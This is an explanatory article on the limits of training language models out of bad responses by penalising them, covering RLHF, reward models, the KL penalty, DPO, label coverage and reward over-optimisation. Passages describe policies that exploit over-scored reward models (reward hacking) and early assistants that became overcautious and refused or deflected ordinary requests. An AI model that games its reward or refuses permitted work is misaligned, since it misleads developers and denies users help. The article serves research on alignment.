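# Why it is hard to train language models out of undesirable responses by penalising them

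## How a language model is trained to avoid a response

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn language models into chat assistants in two stages. They first train the model to predict huge amounts of existing text, much of it from the internet. The model can then write fluently, but it can also reproduce the falsehoods, abuse and dangerous advice in that text. They then adjust the model so that its answers fit their rules, partly by penalising bad answers. The model answers a prompt, a person or another program scores the answer, and if the score is bad, a training step makes that answer less likely.

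An undesirable response is one that breaks the developer's rules or that human judges would reject, because it is harmful, false or otherwise unwanted. Penalising such responses is a hard way to suppress them, mainly because there are so many. A model can answer any prompt in astronomically many ways, but training can penalise only the answers that the model has produced and that a person or an automated system has scored. Penalties still reduce bad behaviour, and in some settings they work well on their own, but results vary widely.

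### The space of possible responses

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. The probability of a complete response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these steps:

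$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole responses, and researchers call this distribution the policy. The probabilities always sum to one. The probability mass of a response, or of a group of responses, is its share of that total. The response space is the set of all token sequences the model could give in answer to a prompt. A standard model gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so no response in this space is strictly impossible.

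LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). With that vocabulary, there are $32{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{450}$, possible responses of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at each step, there would still be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sensible paragraphs.

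For example, a user might write that the neighbour's dog barks all night and ask how to make it stop. The table sorts the possible answers into six groups, each containing a vast number of differently worded responses. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Kind | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour, keep a log of the barking, then ring the council | helpful | 60% |
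| Sleep with earplugs or a white-noise machine | helpful | 22% |
| "I can't advise on disputes between neighbours." | evasive | 15% |
| Hide a sedative in a piece of meat | harmful | 2% |
| Put out poisoned bait | harmful | 0.999% |
| Throw firecrackers over the fence | harmful | 0.001% |

The developer wants the bottom three rows gone, and would like less of the third.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

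The standard way to train a language model to avoid a response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce responses that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the three-stage recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe in detail.

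OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model of the time, to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. One reason for collecting rankings is that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark.

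Training later penalises the responses that labellers rank low, and those rankings depend on the labellers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Under the training instructions, a labeller could defensibly have ranked the response about the sedative above the dismissive one.

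The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

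Here $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. If talking to the neighbour scores 2 and the sedative scores −3, the model predicts that a judge will choose the former with probability $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%. Against an evasive answer with a score of 0, the figure is 88%. A probabilistic rule suits the data, since OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

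$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other, and grows when the order is wrong. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so a score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues fixed one by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

In the third stage people drop out. The policy answers new prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form, known as REINFORCE, the change after one response is

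$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient at the end is the direction to move the parameters to make the response $y$ more likely. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the baseline $b$ is a typical reward, such as the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the reward for $y$ is above the baseline, the parameters move along the gradient. A penalty, or negative update, occurs when the reward is below the baseline, so the parameters move the opposite way and $y$ becomes less likely.

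This scheme penalises an answer for scoring worse than the others sampled with it, which doesn't necessarily mean the answer is bad. Suppose the policy produces four answers about the dog: two that recommend talking to the neighbour, one refusal and one involving a sedative, with scores of 2, 2, 0 and −3. Subtracting the average of the other three scores from each gives +2.33 for each helpful answer, −0.33 for the refusal and −4.33 for the sedative answer, so the refusal is slightly penalised too. If the refusal had appeared with three sedative answers instead, its result would have been +3 and training would have reinforced it.

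The penalty is also coarse. Lambert explains that the simpler algorithms apply one number to the entire response, so if an answer opens with sensible advice and ends with the sedative, the update makes the sensible sentences less likely too. OpenAI used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates a separate value for each token. Once the updates on a batch have lowered a token's probability by more than a set fraction, PPO also stops penalising that token until the policy has produced new answers.

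### The KL penalty

Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

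where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the term: it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

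This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it directly would require adding up a term for each of the $10^{450}$ possible responses, so training approaches the solution by sampling.

Under this formula, a bad score multiplies a response's starting probability by a small number, but never by zero. Before training, the odds of the sedative answer against the advice to talk to the neighbour were 1 to 30. With scores of −3 and 2 respectively, the ideal policy lowers those odds to about 1 to 4,450 when $\beta=1$, but only to 1 to 82 when $\beta=5$. The KL penalty partly counteracts the bad score, because it adds to a response's effective reward as the response becomes rarer than it was in the reference policy.

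Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as reinforcement learning has spread to mathematics and programming, where a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. Many of these training runs omit the KL penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the full training process reduced toxic outputs but did not eliminate them: InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer.

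### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the sampling. The exact solution above expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. They turned it round, to express the reward in terms of the policy. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the factor by which a policy has multiplied a response's original probability, that is, $\pi(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. With $\rho^*$ as the factor for the best policy, the reward is

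$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward $Z(x)$ disappears, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and only the difference between their rewards counts. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy directly, using a fixed set of human comparisons:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

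Here $\rho_\theta$ is the same factor for the policy in training. This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better, and it is far simpler to run. It became the usual method among developers of open models from late 2023, though Lambert thinks full reinforcement learning still tends to give better results for those who have the resources for it.

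The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose talking to the neighbour is the preferred response and the sedative is the rejected one. The gap widens if the preferred response becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely, but it also widens if both become less likely and the rejected one's probability falls further. Lambert notes that this last pattern does occur, and that some of the lost probability may go to responses that are not in the training data.

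### Demonstrations and penalties

Unlike a penalty, a demonstration gives the model the text it should produce. At each position in that text, the training step raises the probability of the demonstrated token and lowers the combined probability of the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary, because the probabilities must sum to one. The developer therefore knows that the probability has moved to the demonstrated answer.

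A penalty lowers the probability of the sedative answer but does not specify what the model should say instead. Picking one response from $10^{450}$ equally likely ones takes about 1,500 bits of information, whereas ruling one out provides almost none. Real responses are not equally likely, and neural networks generalise, so penalising one sedative answer will usually make its close paraphrases less likely too. Experiments are needed to find out how far this effect extends.

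There are two reasons not to rely on demonstrations alone. People can compare answers more easily than they can write excellent ones, and demonstrations don't show the model which of its own responses are mistakes. A thousand examples of good advice about barking dogs don't indicate whether drugging the dog is unacceptable or merely absent from the examples. Negative feedback provides that information, and Lambert counts it among the things that RLHF adds to imitation. A comparison of two responses falls between demonstrations and negative feedback because it includes a better answer as well as a worse one, although the better answer may only be the less bad of two poor attempts.

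### Three separate problems

The difficulty of training out undesirable responses by penalty is really three difficulties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Humans label only a minute fraction of the possible responses, a fraction that Chaudhari and colleagues call output coverage. Even if every ranking in the InstructGPT data had contained nine answers, the labellers would have seen fewer than 300,000 in all. If they rejected the sedative but never saw the poisoned bait, the reward model extrapolates the bait's score, and the result can be wrong.

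Penalising a response makes it less likely but does not specify which other responses become more likely. Suppose that training removes the sedative answers completely. Their 2% must then go to other responses in the table. If it goes to the advice to talk to the neighbour, the penalty has done what the developer wanted. If it goes to the poisoned bait, the share of harmful answers is unchanged, and if it goes to the refusal, the assistant becomes slightly less useful. Even perfect labels for the sedative answers would not determine which of these happens.

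Rare failures also seldom come up in training. A flawless reward model would give the firecracker answer a very low score, but the policy-gradient update acts only on answers the model has produced, and the model produces this one once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who sampled 10,000 answers to this prompt, far more than anyone normally would, would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million users later ask about a barking dog, about ten of them will get this answer.

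## How little of the response space human labels reach

The human labels used to train InstructGPT cover almost none of the text the model could produce. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this gap with two ratios, one for prompts and one for responses.

### Context coverage and output coverage

Imagine a complete list of every prompt a user could type, each paired with every response the model could give. Human feedback exists for a small subset of these pairs. Context coverage, written $\kappa$, is the share of possible prompts that appear in the feedback data. Output coverage, written $\rho$, is the share of possible responses to those labelled prompts on which someone has given feedback:

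$$\kappa=\frac{\text{labelled prompts}}{\text{possible prompts}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{labelled responses}}{\text{possible responses to the labelled prompts}}$$

In a toy language with four words, where every prompt has two words and every response has three, there are $4^2=16$ possible prompts and $4^3=64$ possible responses to each. Suppose a labeller picks four prompts and judges two responses to each. Context coverage is 4/16, or 25%. The four prompts have 256 possible responses in total, and the labeller has judged eight, so output coverage is 8/256, or about 3%. Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of all prompt-response pairs that have a label, which is about 0.8%.

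The ratios are far smaller with a real vocabulary. Suppose labellers judge nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and every response is 100 tokens long. If the model can choose from 32,000 tokens at each step, output coverage is below $10^{-449}$. If we count only sensible paragraphs and assume two plausible continuations per step, coverage is about $7\times10^{-30}$. A million times as many labels would still leave the first figure below $10^{-443}$.

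Chaudhari and colleagues then make the generous assumption that each piece of feedback reveals the true score of the response exactly, and that the reward model reproduces all of these scores without error. Even then, fitting a reward is underdetermined, because many different functions agree with all the data. In the toy language, suppose that every response is either acceptable or unacceptable. The labeller's eight verdicts leave 248 responses to the same four prompts undecided. There are $2^{248}$, or about $5\times10^{74}$, ways to label them, all consistent with the labeller's verdicts, and only one is correct for every response.

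The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the barking dog. A labeller approves of talking to the neighbour and rejects hiding a sedative in meat. These verdicts fit at least three rules: harming the dog is bad, drugging the dog is bad, or any answer mentioning meat is bad. Only the first rule excludes the firecrackers. Because the labels are consistent with all three, which rule the network learns depends on how it tends to generalise.

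### How other surveys treat the problem

*A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) lists "managing large state spaces with limited human feedback" among the challenges of RLHF, where a state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, says that having people judge every output would be too expensive and slow, so developers train a model to imitate human judgements.

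*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), the best-known critique of RLHF, divides the method's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which RLHF cannot fully solve. It classes as fundamental both the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback and the tendency of reward models to generalise badly from correct labels. Both problems follow naturally from human labels covering so few responses, but the paper's argument doesn't start from the number of possible responses.

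Casper and colleagues add that many reward functions can fit the feedback even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether the same number is added to every score. A missing label is more serious because it can leave unclear which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023, since revised), covers robots and games as well as language models. They describe RLHF as designed to cope with scarce labels, because the labelled examples train the reward model and the policy then learns from unlabelled ones. They refer readers to Casper and colleagues for the pitfalls of RLHF.

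The more recent surveys divide the problem into parts. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note that a model often chooses among more than 50,000 tokens at each step, which they treat as an obstacle for certain learning algorithms. They discuss the cost of human annotation separately, as a reason to get feedback from other AI systems instead. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) focuses on how much a single label conveys, and calls the usual choice between two answers "information-sparse".

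All of this evidence comes from argument and review. Chaudhari and colleagues define their ratios and describe them as extremely small, which follows from simple arithmetic, but neither their survey nor the others measure how much of a real model's behaviour its labels effectively cover.

### What one piece of feedback conveys

Labellers usually judge responses written by an earlier version of the model, so their labels cluster around the responses that version was likely to produce. Casper and colleagues would prefer a sample that resembles real use, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. They warn that the usual ways of finding these difficult examples depend on the network's confidence estimates, which can be unreliable.

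A label's form also affects how much a developer learns from it. Here are four ways to reject the answer that recommends a sedative, with the most information each could carry.

| Form | Example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Worse than talking to the neighbour | 1 bit |
| Rating | 1 out of 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Correction | Replace "sedative" with "toy" | about 22 bits |
| Written critique | "Never suggest drugging someone else's animal." | depends on length |

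One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The figure for the correction assumes that the labeller replaces one token in a 100-token answer with another from a vocabulary of 32,000.

A real comparison conveys less than one bit because people disagree. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better of two answers 84% of the time. Two labellers will agree on about 73% of pairs, the rate OpenAI observed, and one comparison will convey only about 0.37 bits about which answer is better. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but together they carry at most 18.5 bits because there are only 362,880 ways to order nine responses.

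Comparisons also give little idea of how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine judges comparing a dull option, which they always value at 1, with a subtle one, which they value at 10 if they notice its merit and at 0 if they don't. They notice it 40% of the time, so the subtle option has the higher average value, at 4, but loses 60% of the comparisons. Similarly, if most labellers overlook a serious danger in an otherwise attractive answer, that answer will win most of its comparisons.

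A rating shows how good or bad the labeller thinks a response is, but people use scales inconsistently, and a single number doesn't give the reason for the score. *Bridging the Gap* gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that calls Portuguese food the best in the world. The machine translation calls it the worst, and the example rating is 0.7. A professional translator marking individual errors would flag "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor grammar error. Corrections show the model what to write instead, but they take more effort and depend on the labeller's skill.

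A written critique, even one sentence long, can settle which rule the labeller had in mind. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a labeller rejecting a model's humorous story about two people in a particular profession. The rejection alone could mean that humour is wrong, that jokes about professions are wrong, or that funny stories shouldn't involve individuals. They report that critiquing summaries takes about three times as long as comparing them.

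Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested how much a model could improve from a few critiques. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, had InstructGPT produce 20 revisions of each summary, kept the revision closest to the feedback, and trained GPT-3 on the revisions they kept. Human judges preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. When judges compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time. The gain was modest, and it can't be credited to the 100 critiques alone, because InstructGPT had already learned from tens of thousands of human rankings before it wrote the revisions.

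In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) sorted a model's summaries into five groups by reward-model score, labelled the groups with words from "Excellent" to "Horrible", and trained the model to write summaries to match each label. When asked for excellent summaries, it matched a PPO-trained model after 19,000 training prompts, against 116,000 for PPO. When they replaced the words with five newly invented tokens, the model beat PPO in only 36% of comparisons. Five words carry no more bits than five arbitrary tokens, so the advantage probably came from what the model already knew about the words. Training on longer, free-form critiques written by GPT-3.5 produced a model no better than the one they started with.

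Some evidence also favours simple comparisons. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset with several forms of feedback on the same responses. Binary choices captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, while scores and written comments added only a little. But this analysis tested how well feedback identifies which of two labelled answers people prefer, which a comparison records directly. To suppress a kind of response, a developer needs to know the rule behind the preference, and the survey recommends written feedback for more specific goals like this.

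### Labels that only show what is worse

Feedback can also miss the good end of the response space. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. They chose the better reply for the helpfulness data, but for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. This produced about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, in which training treated the reply the worker had not chosen as the better one.

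The interface let workers say how strongly they preferred one reply to the other. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so rejecting a reply for being moderately ruder counted as much as rejecting one for explaining how to rob a bank.

They had workers choose the worse reply to explore how badly the model might behave, but each choice also made the conversation worse. From the second turn on, workers were mostly comparing replies in exchanges that had already gone wrong, and the "better" reply was often only the less bad one. They write that the dataset "only tells models what *not* to do".

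Bai and colleagues' data did not teach the model to give a sophisticated response to a harmful request. If a user asks how to drug the neighbour's dog, "I can't answer that" is preferred to a reply that gives a dose. A better answer would explain the danger, ask about the noise and try to talk the user out of the plan. Bai and colleagues call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator" and say their data made it very difficult to train one.

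Their early models instead learned to be cautious everywhere. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. One such model's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range for the labelled replies, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

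Early versions of the experiment asked workers to choose the less harmful reply, but this confused some of them, because they were also trying to provoke harm, and it led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers pick the best possible reply in future, but they did not test that against their original method, so their account of the cause is plausible but not experimentally confirmed. *Constitutional AI*, a later paper from the same group, attributes the assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

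### Why raw counts overstate the gap

RLHF works to some extent despite a coverage of $10^{-449}$. That ratio counts every token sequence as a separate case, including gibberish that no model would write and many rewordings of the same advice, but neural networks don't learn each sequence separately.

Probability mass is a fairer measure of how much the labels cover. In the barking dog example, four kinds of answer (the two helpful kinds, the refusal and the sedative) together hold 99% of the probability. If the reward model gave every rewording of an answer the same score, four labels would cover nearly everything the language model says in response to that prompt.

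There is good evidence that training carries over to unfamiliar text. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that InstructGPT could follow instructions in several languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning was in English and contained few prompts about programming. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a few thousand conversations from an outside dataset, in which people had tried to provoke other chatbots. The model gave significantly lower scores to the replies marked as harmful, even though these were probably quite unlike its training text.

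Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of responses to label can matter even when the number of labels, and so the negligible fraction of the response space they cover, stays the same. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from their initial model, and a second on the same number drawn equally from that model and two improved sources: replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

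Models can also generalise too far. An early version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. Chaudhari and colleagues think the model had probably generalised from its training on violent requests to a harmless one that shared a word with them.

So the number of labels a developer needs depends on how many distinct kinds of bad answer there are, and on whether the network groups them as a person would, rather than on the number of possible responses. If a developer can list all the kinds of error in a narrow task, a few labels for each may be enough. With open-ended questions, some kinds will be missing from the list. In the dog example, the four labels leave out 1% of the probability, all of it on answers involving poisoned bait and firecrackers.

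## Training a reward model to judge responses nobody has labelled

Nobody labelled the firecracker answer in the barking dog example, but the reward model still scores it. Scoring another answer only requires running a program, so the reward model is the first remedy for sparse labels. This remedy relies on the assumption that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that developers expect a reward model's errors on new text to shrink faster than the policy's as the number of labels grows.

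### What the scores have to get right

A penalty depends on how far a score falls below the baseline, so the reward model has to score the firecracker answer below the answers the policy usually gives, but it doesn't have to give it one exact score.

A reward model's errors matter when they put a response on the wrong side of the baseline, because training then makes a bad response more common or a good one less common. For example, a reward model that has learned to mark down any answer mentioning meat will penalise the suggestion that the neighbour leave the dog a bone to chew at night.

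It is easier to notice when a reward model scores an answer too high than when it scores one too low. Training makes an over-scored answer more frequent, so a developer who reads enough outputs will come across it. The developer has to realise that an under-scored answer is missing, because training makes it rarer.

Chaudhari and colleagues also point out that developers can't observe the true quality they are trying to improve. They can confirm that the policy's average score has risen, but the score comes from the same reward model whose accuracy is in doubt.

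### The cost of a wrong score

Chaudhari and colleagues derive an expression for the damage. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, which a perfect judge would give, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. A policy's performance $J$ is the average true reward of its answers. They take the ideal policy under each reward, using the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, and subtract one performance from the other. The gap is

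$$\Delta J\;\propto\sum_{x\ \text{unlabelled}}\;\sum_{y}\; d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\Big|e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}-e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big|\,\big|r^*(x,y)\big|$$

where $d(x)$ is how often users send the prompt $x$. An error costs more if the prompt is common, if the starting model was already likely to give the response, and if the response is very good or very bad. The size of the error enters through an exponential, so scoring a response far too high costs much more than scoring it equally far too low. The KL penalty's strength $\beta$ divides the scores inside the exponential, so a strong penalty shrinks the effect of every error.

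The expression is a rough guide because it adds up all the errors, although in practice some cancel out. It covers only unlabelled prompts, on the assumption that the reward model is right about every response to a labelled prompt. Labellers see almost none of those responses, so the same errors can occur there. The expression also omits the factors that make each policy's probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward model gives the earplug answer 0 instead of 2. With $\beta=1$, that error adds 2.8 to the sum, but the policy's true average reward falls only from 1.95 to 1.94, because most of the lost probability goes to the equally good advice to talk to the neighbour.

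A calculation for the dog prompt shows the effect of scoring one response too highly. Suppose the true rewards are 2 for both helpful answers, 0 for the refusal and −3 for all three harmful answers. The reward model scores every response correctly except the firecrackers, which it scores at 6. The table gives the ideal policy for four strengths of the KL penalty, starting from the probabilities in the first section. The remaining probability in each case goes to the refusal.

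| $\beta$ | Helpful | Sedative or bait | Firecrackers | Average score from reward model | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 3% | 0.001% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.2% | 0.002% | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.0002% | 3.5% | 2.13 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | almost 0% | 99% | 5.96 | −2.95 |

With a strong penalty, the error does almost no harm, but the policy still recommends a sedative or poison in more than one in a hundred answers. As the penalty weakens, those answers disappear and the firecracker answer, which the original model gave once in 100,000 attempts, becomes nearly the only one. The reward model's average score rises steadily down the table, so a developer watching that score would think the policy was improving. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this trade-off. Raising $\beta$ limits the harm from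 bad scores, but it also keeps the policy close to the flawed model it started from.

The table describes where training ends up if it runs to completion. In practice, training doesn't reinforce the firecracker answer until the policy first produces it. The answer then earns about four points more than the baseline, so the update makes it more likely. Each time the policy produces it again, another update raises its probability further, so it appears more and more often.

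### Over-optimisation in experiments

In what researchers call over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

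They optimised with either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ doesn't train the policy, but it still exploits the proxy's errors. If the firecracker answer has the top score, best-of-60,000 will return it 45% of the time.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$, the gain in gold score followed

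$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. They fitted this curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with $\log d$ in the brackets fitted better.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, but training once on four times as many helped substantially.

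Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also show that random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing responses with higher scores would always bring some improvement, though less than the scores implied. For the true score to fall, the proxy must make other kinds of errors, such as greatly overrating a few bad responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

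More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much the true reward can improve:

$$\text{gain}\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$ sets the limit. A developer should therefore let the policy move further as labels accumulate, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would raise the limit by about a sixth.

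They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Each proxy then chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a linear function of $M$ explained 57%. Because $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The trend also held when they randomly reversed a third of the labels.

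The derivation assumes that labels carry no information about unlabelled responses, so it treats those responses as average. Real reward models do generalise, but the proxies' gains still grew slowly on prompts they had never seen. Nobody trained a policy in this experiment, and the labels came from a model instead of people. The formula also concerns average reward. A harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 attempts barely changes the average, so a reward model can reach the limit and still misjudge that answer.

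### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Human labels mostly cover responses similar to the starting model's, so the reward model has fewer relevant labels to learn from as training changes the policy. Collecting new human labels on the current policy's responses would fix this, but it is slow and expensive, so several groups have looked for alternatives.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels with new weights. They argue that a network too simple to represent human preferences exactly will fit them best where its training data are densest. Even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses would then leave it inaccurate for a later policy. Their method pauses training, gives each labelled pair a weight

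$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and retrains the reward model. If both responses in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair counts 100 times as much. The KL penalty then measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as the judge. A model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, and 73.6% of the time when they retrained the reward model twice during training. Both figures are averages over three runs, while most of their other comparisons use a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points.

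Reweighting may not be the main reason for the improvement. The raw weights varied so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of 100 million to about 1.02. In a separate test, moving the KL penalty's reference point without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't help with the firecracker answer if no labelled pair contains anything like it.

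In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use new responses that the reward model labels itself. They add a component that predicts the average score for each prompt. During training, the policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, and the method discards those that score close to the prediction. It then adjusts the reward model to raise the remaining high scores and lower the remaining low ones.

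This raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult instructions, compared with 30.2% for one trained with the original. These gains are modest, and the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters. The method can sharpen distinctions that the reward model already draws correctly, but it has no outside check on whether the scores are right. An over-scored answer about firecrackers would be above the predicted average, so the update would push its score even higher.

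### Repairing scores that led to bad behaviour

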